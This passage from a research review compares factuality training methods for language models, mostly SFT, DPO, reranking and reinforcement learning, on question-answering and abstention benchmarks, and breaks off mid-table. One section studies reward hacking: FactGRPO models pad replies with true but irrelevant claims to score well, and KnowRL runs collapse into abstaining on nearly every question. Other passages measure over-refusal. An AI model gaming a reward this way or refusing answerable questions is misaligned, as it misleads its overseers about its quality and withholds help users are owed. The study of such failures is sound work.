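| FAITH | 17.0 | 2.9 | 80.1 | 17.5 | −63.1 |

On SimpleQA, FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, while accuracy on all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. The untrained model got 34 of its 188 attempted questions right, and the FLAME model got 32 of 149. Accuracy on attempted questions rose because the FLAME model gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer correct ones.

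That is still an improvement for most users, since the FLAME model scores higher at any λ above about 0.05. The significance test that Amatya and colleagues used for short questions compares yes-or-no outcomes, such as correct or not correct, so it does not detect a shift from wrong answers to abstentions. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of 3.0 points for the 3.7-point fall in wrong answers, and 8.6 points for the 3.4-point rise in accuracy on attempted questions. The FLAME model probably guessed less often, but there is only weak evidence that its remaining answers were more reliable.

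FactGRPO had the opposite effect on SimpleQA. The model attempted 398 more questions and got 18 more right and 380 more wrong, a success rate of 4.5% on the extra attempts. On TruthfulQA it abstained more than the untrained model, and its accuracy was 18 points lower. Some of those abstentions may be replies cut off by the test's 256-token limit, because the model's answers had become much longer (almost five times as long on SimpleQA). FactAlign and KnowRL, which the tables omit, stayed within two points of the untrained model's accuracy on both sets.

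### Most of the change came from SFT

Amatya and colleagues also tested each method after its SFT stage alone, which separates the effect of SFT from that of the DPO or reinforcement learning that follows.

| Correct answers (%) | SimpleQA, SFT stage | SimpleQA, full method | TruthfulQA, SFT stage | TruthfulQA, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2.9 | 3.2 | 43.1 | 42.4 |
| KnowRL | 2.9 | 3.2 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
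| FactGRPO | 5.4 | 5.2 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 4.6 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

The second stage changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points and abstention by at most 0.9, and none of the accuracy changes was significant. FLAME's extra abstentions on SimpleQA and the heavy losses of FactGRPO and FAITH on TruthfulQA were already present after SFT. Reinforcement learning still changed individual answers, correcting 38 of FactGRPO's wrong TruthfulQA answers and making 42 correct ones wrong. Amatya and colleagues think the second stage had little left to change because SFT had already set the format and length of the answers.

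The original FAITH results fit this account. Dong and colleagues reported that, on Llama-3-8B, the full method's accuracy on known questions was 10.0 percentage points higher than ordinary SFT's, averaged over four question sets. Adding the description of the model's knowledge to the SFT prompt accounted for 8.2 of those points. Reinforcement learning added 1.2, and a final stage that corrects answers with retrieved documents added 0.6.

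The original FactGRPO results do not fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues started from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the share of supported claims on six sets of long-answer prompts. SFT raised the average from 45.0% to 55.9%. Adding DPO after SFT raised it to 67.8%, and adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 68.1%. The two methods differed more in helpfulness. GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's replies to the starting model's in only 37.8% of comparisons, against 54.4% for reinforcement learning.

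In the KnowRL paper, Ren and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 300 SimpleQA questions. The preferred answers in the DPO pairs came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| SimpleQA (%) | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7 | 20.3 | 78.0 |
| SFT | 7.7 | 9.0 | 83.3 |
| DPO | 4.0 | 8.0 | 88.0 |

SFT gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than DPO, though both methods increased wrong answers. Which method gave fewer wrong answers depended on decoding. When Ren and colleagues sampled five replies per question at a temperature of 0.6, SFT still gave more correct answers than DPO (8.5% against 4.6%) but also more wrong ones (82.5% against 76.3%).

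### Published claims, rebuilt

FLAME used most of the compute in the first part of the reproduction, because Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-2-70B in full. The table shows each model's biography score and its win rate on general instructions against the model in the second row.

| Llama-2-70B | FActScore, published | FActScore, rebuilt | Win rate, published | Win rate, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
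| SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| The same, then DPO for instruction-following | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FLAME, SFT stage only | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 19.3 |
| FLAME, full method | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 37.7 |

FActScore levels are comparable only within a column, because the rebuilt version retrieved its evidence differently. FLAME's lead over the standard recipe in the second row shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The claim that greater accuracy does not reduce helpfulness did not hold, because the rebuilt FLAME model won only 37.7% of comparisons. On FAVA, a third test with 141 information-seeking prompts, FLAME's published lead of 6.0 points became a deficit of 0.6.

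The rebuilt version closely reproduced the drop in FActScore from DPO for instruction-following, which was 2.4 points in the original and 2.3 in the rebuild. FLAME's SFT stage, before any DPO, scored highest in both versions, though its 0.4-point lead in the rebuild is too small to mean much.

Amatya and colleagues had to replace several parts of the original setup, which may partly explain their lower win rate. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 that judged the original comparisons.

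FactAlign's released model improved on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as its developers had reported. On 190 prompts, unsupported claims per reply fell from 14.7 to 12.0, and supported claims per reply rose from 30.5 to 32.4. F1@100, which combines the share of supported claims with their number (up to 100), rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2).

Retraining FactAlign from scratch on a smaller model lowered F1@100 by 2.6 points, whereas the paper reported a gain of 24.8. The retraining left out a set of general preference data. The score also fell, by 0.4 points, in the paper's own run without those data, so the gain seems to depend heavily on the data and not just on the KTO loss.

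KnowRL's headline accuracy gain reproduced, but it came from the model abstaining more. The paper measures accuracy only on attempted questions, and by that measure accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model. However, the abstention rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's own table shows a milder version of this pattern. On the paper's 300 questions, abstentions rose from 20% to 41%, wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, and the model gave five correct answers both before and after training.

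The other two methods gained much less than their papers reported. The rebuilt FactGRPO run raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the number of supported claims fell instead of rising. In the FAITH rebuild, reinforcement learning added 0.33 points instead of the published 1.20. The rebuilt model almost never abstained, although 17% to 56% of the questions counted as unknown, depending on the test set.

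### Irrelevant truths, one-word answers and mass abstention

The main part of FactGRPO's reward is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the reply and S is the number that web searches support. "I don't know" alone scores 0 because it contains no claims, the same score as a reply in which every claim is false. "I don't know" followed by 14 true statements about something else scores 14/15, or 0.93.

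When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the rebuilt model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do in general. This reply scored 0.93 for factuality. Chen and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in early experiments and added a bonus for replies that a judge prefers to the original model's. The bonus is at most 0.1, so it can't outweigh a large gain in score from irrelevant claims.

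Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contain true but irrelevant claims. The exploit is real, but that figure is weak evidence that training caused it, because rates among the methods that answer at length ranged from 36% to 46%, and FactGRPO's was the lowest.

FAITH produced the shortest answers. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 after SFT and stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning. SFT trained the model on the brief reference answers from question sets, so it learned to reply to everything with a few words. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 35.1% for the untrained model to 37.4%, the highest of any method, but the average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 0.4.

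The FAITH reward also gives the model no incentive to abstain. The reward is one point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty for the model's state of knowledge. In Dong and colleagues' formula, that bonus or penalty depends only on the question, so it is the same for every reply to that question. An abstention therefore earns the same as a wrong answer, as it does under right-or-wrong grading.

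KnowRL errs in the other direction. Its correctness term gives an answer with probability p of being correct an average reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and always gives 1 for abstaining. Abstaining therefore scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds, the threshold for λ = 2. A model that gets 2% of SimpleQA questions right would maximize this term by abstaining on nearly all of them.

Four of the five KnowRL training runs ended with the model abstaining on 97% to 100% of questions. Of these four, two used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, and three skipped the initial SFT stage. The fifth run included that stage, used the paper's learning rate, and ended with the model abstaining on 0.2% of questions. The model did not learn to abstain selectively in any of the five runs.

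### How much the scores depend on the checker

For long answers, Amatya and colleagues used 495 biography prompts and 253 general instructions that call for facts. VeriScore extracted the claims from each reply and checked them against ten web search results. They then varied one part of the scoring at a time:

| Change in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search | Share of supported claims falls by about 20 points for methods that answer at length |
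| Irrelevant claims no longer count as supported | Share falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions |
| gpt-oss-120b as grader instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change |
| Number of supported claims required for full marks | F1 can shift by more than 0.1 for identical replies |

Some of these changes also alter the ranking of the models. On biographies, FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia evidence, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, so some apparently false claims are true but missing from one article. On TruthfulQA, the new grader reduced FactAlign's lead over the untrained model from 1.9 points to 0.3, while FactGRPO and FAITH had large losses under both graders.

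When VeriScore scored the same replies twice, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. FactGRPO's only significant gain on long answers was a rise in F1 from 0.325 to 0.342 on biographies after relevance filtering. This gain disappeared when the researchers raised the number of supported claims required for full marks from 20 to 23.

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims they agreed on. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its scores probably understate how much of each reply is true. Similarly, the researchers agreed with 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

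Checker errors matter especially for DPO and reinforcement learning, because developers use the same kind of checker to build preference pairs or rewards. If a checker is wrong about a third of the claims it marks as unsupported, training on its judgments will often teach a model to leave out true but obscure facts.

### Does a null result refute the original papers?

The result is better evidence of how easily another team can reuse these methods than of whether the original measurements were right, and its strength varies by method. It is weakest as evidence against FactGRPO. Chen and colleagues trained all of the model's weights for about 3,700 steps on 40 H100 processors, while the reproduction ran for 400 steps and its reward barely rose. Amatya and colleagues had predicted that such a short run would fall far short of the published gain, and they describe the result as a limit on what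 a tenth of the training can do.

The rebuilt run also used a small adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This may not matter much in reinforcement learning, since *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which LoRA matched full training even with very small adapters. However, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full training does in instruction tuning, and that its results depend more on the learning rate. The FactGRPO rebuild kept a learning rate chosen for full training, which may have left the model little changed. Adapters don't explain the KnowRL or FAITH results, because the developers of both methods used them too.

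The common test of FLAME, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, left out the main component of the method, which is training on the model's own answers. Amatya and colleagues reused SFT data from the 70B experiment, so the targets came from Llama-2-70B and from people. The null result is therefore weak evidence against FLAME. The 70B rebuild did use the model's own answers, and there FLAME kept a smaller advantage in accuracy.

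Small gains could also have gone undetected. With 817 questions and accuracy near 42%, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 5 points, or somewhat less when both answer the same questions. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once on the common model, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. When another team repeated Cheng and colleagues' SFT training, one result changed by far more than most of the differences here.

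The large losses are harder to dismiss. FAITH's 25-point drop on TruthfulQA is well beyond sampling error and appears under both graders. The short SFT targets are an obvious cause. More reinforcement learning might not fix the drop, because short answers can still earn the reward. Dong and colleagues, however, tested their method only on short-answer questions, where replying in a few words does no harm.

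Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. By the time of writing, only the FAITH team had replied. They supplied the training data for the retrieval stage, which the rebuild had left out, and confirmed that they had lost that stage's Llama-3 settings. The data arrived too late for the experiments, so the fair comparison for the rebuilt FAITH is with the published version without retrieval, in which reinforcement learning had added only 1.2 points.

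## Experiments at several model sizes

Most direct comparisons so far used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their rankings of the methods may not hold for larger models. A larger model can answer more questions correctly, so it has fewer questions to abstain on, and its samples contain more correct answers for a reranker to select. Several teams have repeated part of the comparison at different model sizes, but none has done this with SFT, DPO and reranking together.

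### SFT and DPO change places on school arithmetic

Li trained Qwen 2.5 chat models of four sizes as part of a project of about 240 training runs. To study the effect of model size, Li ranked SFT against DPO and related methods on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Li used the reference solutions for SFT and pairs of model-generated solutions for DPO, so the two methods differed in their data as well as their loss.

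| Correct on GSM8K (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |

SFT led by 5.3 points at 1.5B and 3.9 at 3B, but DPO led by 7.4 at 7B. Li concludes that rankings at 3B or below do not predict what happens at 7B.

The 3B column looks wrong, since the 3B model starts out far below the 1.5B one. The reason is answer format. These are strict scores, which count an answer only if the model writes it in the required form. A flexible score, which accepts other forms, gives the untrained 3B model 62.9%. Li reports flexible scores for the original runs at three sizes:

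| Flexible score (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 42.9 | 85.0 |

On this score, SFT and DPO are level at 3B, where the margin of error is nearly 4 points. Both left the 3B model almost 20 points worse than before training, although both had improved it on the strict score. At 7B, DPO's lead shrinks to 4.7 points, still outside the margin of about 3. Format therefore accounts for only part of the reversal between 1.5B and 7B.

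Random variation between runs is harder to rule out. Researchers normally check for it by repeating a run with different seeds, the numbers that determine how the software shuffles the data. Li discovered that the software had ignored the seed, so repeated SFT and DPO runs were mostly exact copies. Retraining at 1.5B with three working seeds lowered DPO's average from 51.2% to 49.1% and barely changed SFT's. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a difference as large as SFT's lead at that size. The 7B figures predate the fix, so each is in effect a single run. If DPO varies as much at 7B as at 3B, a 7.4-point lead is unlikely to be luck, but a 4.7-point lead is less certain.

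Li trained the 7B models with LoRA adapters and the smaller ones in full, which also complicates the comparison. As a check, Li trained the 3B model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with adapters, while DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%. Li takes this as evidence that size caused the reversal. The check is weak because it uses the strict score, and 3B is the one size at which that score missed most of the correct answers because of their format. The adapter score for SFT also equals that of the original full-training run to two decimal places (18.04%), which is an odd coincidence for two different kinds of training. Full training at 7B would have answered the question directly, but it was beyond the available hardware.

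The methods scored almost the same on other tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.5B model scored 27.0% after SFT and 26.5% after DPO. On three general tests of science and common sense, the 7B model averaged 68.8% after SFT, 68.7% after DPO and 68.9% with neither.

The study does not measure factual recall on open questions, abstention or reranking. GSM8K gives a score of zero to both a wrong answer and an "I don't know". The reversal shows that whether SFT or DPO scores higher can depend on model size, but it gives no reason to expect DPO to do better on factual questions at 7B. Yang, Zang and colleagues found SFT ahead on such questions in six of nine cases with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

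### SFT with abstentions at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

Cheng and colleagues measured factual answers and abstentions at several model sizes, but only for SFT. They relabelled the TriviaQA questions for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2-chat, again counting a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct, and trained each model on its own labels.

| SFT on TriviaQA (%) | 7B | 13B | 70B |
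|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.6 | 33.9 | 57.8 |
| Justified abstention | 46.2 | 41.4 | 22.7 |
| Over-refusal | 19.2 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| Wrong | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Truthful rate | 74.75 | 75.35 | 80.55 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 82.6 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Score at λ = 3 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 31.8 |

The step from 7B to 13B changed the truthful rate by less than the 1.1-point margin of error, while the step to 70B raised it by 5.2 points. The hallucination rate rose with size because the 70B model attempted almost twice as many questions as the 7B model. Per hundred questions, the 70B model gave 29.2 more correct answers and 2.7 more wrong ones, so it scores higher at any λ below about 11.

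Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at telling what they know from what they don't. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the questions labeled as known differ from model to model. If each model made few mistakes on known questions and was right on about a third of the unknown questions it attempted, as the 7B model apparently was, then about 64% of the test questions would be known to the 70B model, compared with 45% for the 7B model. The 70B model would have refused about 17% of its known questions, compared with 43% for the 7B model, and abstained on about 64% of its unknown ones, compared with 84%. Most of the change is that the larger model answers more often, which is appropriate if it knows more. The remaining improvement in telling known from unknown questions is small, and it disappears if the 70B model was right on half of the unknown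 questions it attempted.

The researchers also chose the final 70B model differently. They kept the version that did best on validation questions at the smaller sizes, but kept the last version at 70B because the one with the lowest validation loss refused too many questions it could answer. This choice may explain some of the fall in over-refusal.

The 7B ranking may not hold at 70B. DPO and reranking beat SFT on TriviaQA at 7B largely by answering known questions that SFT refused, and SFT refuses fewer of those at 70B. But SFT's advantage was on unknown questions, and a 70B model has fewer of them too. The first change helps SFT and the second hurts it, and only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

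### Reranking at 175 and 280 billion parameters

The main evidence on reranking with very large models comes from two systems built before DPO existed. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. They used about 6,000 human demonstrations for SFT, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. The judges' first criterion was whether an answer contained unsupported information. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations posted on Reddit.

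At 175 billion parameters, people preferred the answer a reward model ranked highest out of 64 to a single answer from the SFT model 68% of the time. When Nakano and colleagues used the same reward model for reinforcement learning instead, that figure was only 58%. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking was hardly better than reranking alone. The three methods came in the same order in Cheng and colleagues' TriviaQA test at 7B. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and assess afterwards which had been useful. A model answering from memory would not have that advantage.

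The tests at three model sizes can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also used more samples. The 760-million-parameter model used 4, the 13-billion model 16 and the 175-billion model 64. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose across the three models to 54%. This rise didn't depend on abstaining, since the system almost always attempted an answer, whereas GPT-3 with a cautious prompt had replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.

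Nakano and colleagues also found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy at predicting human preferences by about 0.4 points, while doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.8 points. At those rates, doubling the data improves accuracy as much as making the model about 23 times larger, although the trend for size was noisy.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. GopherCite answers with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

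| Plausible and supported (%) | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reranking added 29.6 points to SFT on Natural Questions and 21.5 on ELI5, far more than the margins of error of about 12 points. The last two rows are too close to tell apart on either dataset.

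GopherCite also shows that a reranker can abstain. Menick and colleagues trained the model always to answer, and had the system return "I don't know" whenever the top reward fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the system attempted 70% of the questions, over 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. Per hundred questions on Natural Questions, that is about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 and 20 when it answers everything. Giving up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones is worthwhile if λ is above about 1.3. On ELI5, the system gave up 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.6.

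Applying the threshold to the reward worked better than applying it to the model's own probability for its answer. The reward threshold also worked across different questions, although Bradley–Terry training does not make scores comparable from one question to the next. This may be because the reward model was also trained to predict whether a single reply was both plausible and supported, a judgement that means the same thing for every question.

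Menick and colleagues varied the size of the answering model while keeping the same 7-billion-parameter reward model and up to 64 samples. Larger models gave better answers, and the 280B model did best. A reward model one-fortieth the size of the answering model was therefore still useful, though its task was easier than scoring recalled facts because its input included the quotation.

On TruthfulQA, rewarding support instead of truth led to many answers that were supported but false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters found 59.3% of the reranked answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. The original Gopher, with a prompt and no quotations, gave true answers 31.0% of the time.

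Later work has reduced the need for human ratings. *SelfCite* (2025) takes its reward from the language model itself. A citation is good if the model would no longer give the same response without the cited text, and would still give it with the cited text alone. Using this reward for both best-of-n reranking and preference training improved citation quality by up to 5.3 points. This comes closer to comparing reranking with DPO, but it concerns the choice of citations rather than the truth of answers. The two studies that compared reranking with both SFT and DPO, by Cheng and colleagues and by Janiak, Moska and colleagues, used 7B models. The results at 175 and 280 billion parameters therefore support reranking over SFT when documents are available, but leave open how it compares with DPO.

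### Factuality-aware DPO from 1 to 14 billion parameters

Chaduvula and colleagues tested DPO on the widest range of model sizes. They trained seven chat models with plain DPO and with F-DPO, their version that requires a wider margin between true and false replies. They tried SFT only on the 14B model, so the comparison across sizes covers only the two kinds of DPO and the untrained model.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
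|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

F-DPO had a lower rate than plain DPO at every size, which makes this the most stable ranking in the section. The comparison with the untrained model is less regular. Chaduvula and colleagues write that larger models gain more, and the 14B model fits that description, but the model family seems to matter at least as much. F-DPO lowered the rate by 34 points on Qwen3-8B and by 0.4 on the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B. (Gemma also had much less room to improve.)

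Gemma-2 is the only family in the table with two sizes from the same generation. F-DPO made the 2B model slightly worse and the 9B model slightly better. Every reported rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. With that many prompts, both changes are within the margin of error. The effect of plain DPO shows no trend with size, since it improved only the smallest model and Qwen3-8B.

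Chaduvula and colleagues did not count abstentions, so a lower hallucination rate could come from more correct answers or more cautious ones. They describe F-DPO's answers to TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise.

### Whether refusals stay justified as the model grows

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 chat models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions that take several searches, and they counted abstentions. They compared a reward for correct answers only with one that also gives credit for some abstentions.

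The model makes eight attempts at each training question, and an abstention earns half a point only if none of the eight is correct. In a trial run, a reward of this kind taught the model to give up early instead of searching. Liu and colleagues therefore switched the abstention reward off for the first part of training unless abstentions fell below 5%, and applied it more widely once accuracy stopped rising. The table gives averages over four question sets. Most of its figures for abstentions and wrong answers are estimates based on the reported accuracy and precision.

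| | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reward for correct answers only (%) | 45.1 | 51.7 | 56.6 |
| Correct, BAPO (%) | 44.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Wrong, reward for correct answers only (%) | 55 | 48 | 43 |
| Wrong, BAPO (%) | 38 | 36 | 28 |
| Abstained, BAPO (%) | 17 | 14 | 18 |

BAPO scores higher at all three sizes for any λ above about 0.2. The drop in correct answers grows with model size, from 0.3 to 2.6 points, but stays small compared with the drop in wrong answers.

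Liu and colleagues also tested whether the abstentions were justified. They took the questions on which the BAPO model abstained and measured how often the model trained only for correct answers failed on them. The failure rate was 74.7% at 3B and 76.7% at both 7B and 14B. It stayed nearly flat even though the larger models fail less often overall. Abstaining at random would pick questions with a failure rate of about 55% at 3B and 43% at 14B, so the advantage over random abstention grew from roughly 20 percentage points to 33.

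At 7B the researchers also tried a form of SFT, training the model on its own correct attempts and on abstentions for questions where it had none. The resulting model answered an average of 21.7% of questions correctly and about 19% incorrectly, and abstained on about 60%. It scores higher than BAPO once the penalty λ exceeds about 1.7. In Cheng and colleagues' study, SFT overtook DPO at a similar penalty, about 2.1. Without SFT results at 3B and 14B, we can't tell whether the crossover with BAPO changes with model size.

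### An experiment on all three methods

The existing studies leave the following gaps:

| Study | Sizes | Methods repeated as size changed | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 0.5B to 7B | SFT and DPO | Arithmetic |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7B to 70B | SFT | Factual answers and abstention |
| Nakano and colleagues | 760M to 175B | Reranking, with more samples at larger sizes | Human preference and truthfulness |
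| Menick and colleagues | 1.4B to 280B | Reranking | Answers supported by quotations |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | 1B to 14B | DPO and F-DPO | Factuality as rated by a model |
| Liu and colleagues | 3B to 14B | Reinforcement learning | Factual answers and abstention |

Testing the three-way ranking would require at least four sizes of one model family, for example from 1 to 70 billion parameters, because differences between families could hide the effect of size. At each size, researchers would first fine-tune a model on self-generated data for half of the training questions. They would then use the other half for more SFT, for DPO, and to train a reward model that reranks the first model's samples. All three methods would then share a starting point and a set of questions. The preference pairs should rank correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. They should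 also include pairs that rank correct answers above wrong ones, which are missing from Cheng and colleagues' data.

The main results should be the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers on one fixed set of questions, with scores for λ from 0 to 9. The truthful rate would be a poor main measure because which questions count as known changes with model size. To correct for larger models' greater knowledge, researchers could also build a second test set for each model, with equal numbers of questions that it answers correctly in 0–20% of samples, 20–40%, and so on. If the methods' ranking changed with model size on the fixed set but not on the second set, the likely cause would be the mix of known and unknown questions.

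For reranking, researchers should vary n from 1 to 64 at every size and, as a control, take a majority vote among the same samples. They should also compare a reward model scaled with the answering model to one of fixed size. For SFT and DPO, they should tune the learning rate separately at each size and use the same rule to choose the final version. Comparing full training with adapter training at two or more sizes would test the explanation that Li could not exclude at 7B.

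The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary. In Li's experiments at 1.5B, plain DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five runs. If the other methods vary as much, five runs of each would give a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference between two methods at one size, and about 4 points for the change in that difference between two sizes. That would be enough to clearly detect the swing Li reported, from SFT leading by 5.3 points to DPO leading by 7.4, but not a gap as small as the 1.07 points between reranking and DPO on TriviaQA.

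Training four models at each of four sizes, with five runs of each, would take 80 training runs. The smaller runs would be cheap, since Li's whole project took about 235 processor-hours and cost roughly $700. The largest would use most of the budget. Cheng and colleagues needed 32 processors to fine-tune their 70B model once.

Comparing accuracy on attempted questions at equal coverage would show why reranking improved or worsened relative to the other methods as model size increased. If larger reward models are better at recognising correct names, reranking should beat a majority vote by a growing margin even when both answer the same questions. If they are only better at predicting which questions the answering model can answer correctly, an SFT or DPO model with a well-chosen threshold could do the same job with one generation per question instead of 64.

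## Measurements of large released models

Developers of large models usually apply SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning one after another, with different data at each stage, so a test of the finished model measures their combined effect. Some developers also release checkpoints saved between stages, and comparing these is the closest available substitute for a controlled experiment.

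### What AbstentionBench counts

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, and tested 20 models on it. Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of those questions on which the model abstained. A model that abstained on everything would have a recall of 100%, so they also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets.

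Abstention here includes correcting a false premise, asking what the user meant, and answering with clear caveats. Most of the questions are ones that nobody could answer as asked, such as the Prednisone question that omits the dog's weight, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge. It would count "I don't know" as an unjustified abstention if the question was obscure but had an answer.

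A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of the 150 replies in the final check, a sample small enough to leave a margin of error of about 5 points. It missed 17% of the real abstentions, and its reported precision implies that it also counted about 9% of the other replies as abstentions. Errors of that size would shrink a true 10-point difference in recall between two models to about 7 points. The judge's instructions also stated whether each question called for abstention. This may have led it to read unclear replies as the correct behaviour, which would raise both recall and precision.

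### Tülu 3 after each training stage

The Allen Institute for AI trained the Tülu 3 family of models from Llama 3.1. It released versions from after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions that a program can check. In the table, accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model got right, and both measures are averages over the datasets.

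| | 8B: recall (%) | 8B: accuracy (%) | 70B: recall (%) | 70B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before post-training | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| After SFT | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| After DPO | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| After reinforcement learning | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

The DPO stage raised recall by 10 points and accuracy by 9 at both sizes, so the models became better at answering and at abstaining. SFT raised accuracy the most but raised recall only at 70B.

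The average at 8B is flat because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Kirichenko and colleagues found that SFT and DPO improved recall in most of their six situations, but recall dropped sharply during SFT when the context lacked a necessary detail. That situation accounts for 12 of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets, so it has a large effect on the average. They suggest that the training data contained few prompts of this kind. If nearly every word problem in an SFT set comes with a solution, the model learns to produce a solution even when a number is missing.

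Some of the gains may come from training on similar questions. Seven of the 30 datasets and subsets come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, and Tülu's training data included CoCoNot's training portion. The models also became more likely to abstain unnecessarily on questions about recent events.

The 10-point gain in recall came from DPO and its data together, applied after SFT. More SFT on the preferred replies might have achieved part of it. Abstentions also rose after the DPO stage in Becker and colleagues' comparison of OLMo 3 models, but fell after DPO in Song and colleagues' experiment with images. A DPO stage can evidently raise or lower abstention, depending on its preference pairs.

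Reinforcement learning lowered recall by 2 points at 8B and 1 point at 70B. These changes are small, and each comes from a single training run. We would expect a drop when the reward gives no credit for abstaining, although the rewarded tasks were mathematics and instruction-following, and most of the benchmark's questions are neither.

### Model size and reasoning

Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. Accuracy rose only from 70% to 74%. The highest recall among the 20 models was 71%, for Qwen2.5 32B, followed by 69% for GPT-4o. A larger model has learned more facts, but that doesn't help it detect that a question omits necessary information, such as a dog's weight. The nearly flat recall on such questions is compatible with the controlled experiments, in which larger models were better at choosing when to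 abstain on facts they might not have learned.

Reasoning training had a much larger effect than size. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models from which their developers had trained them:

| | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
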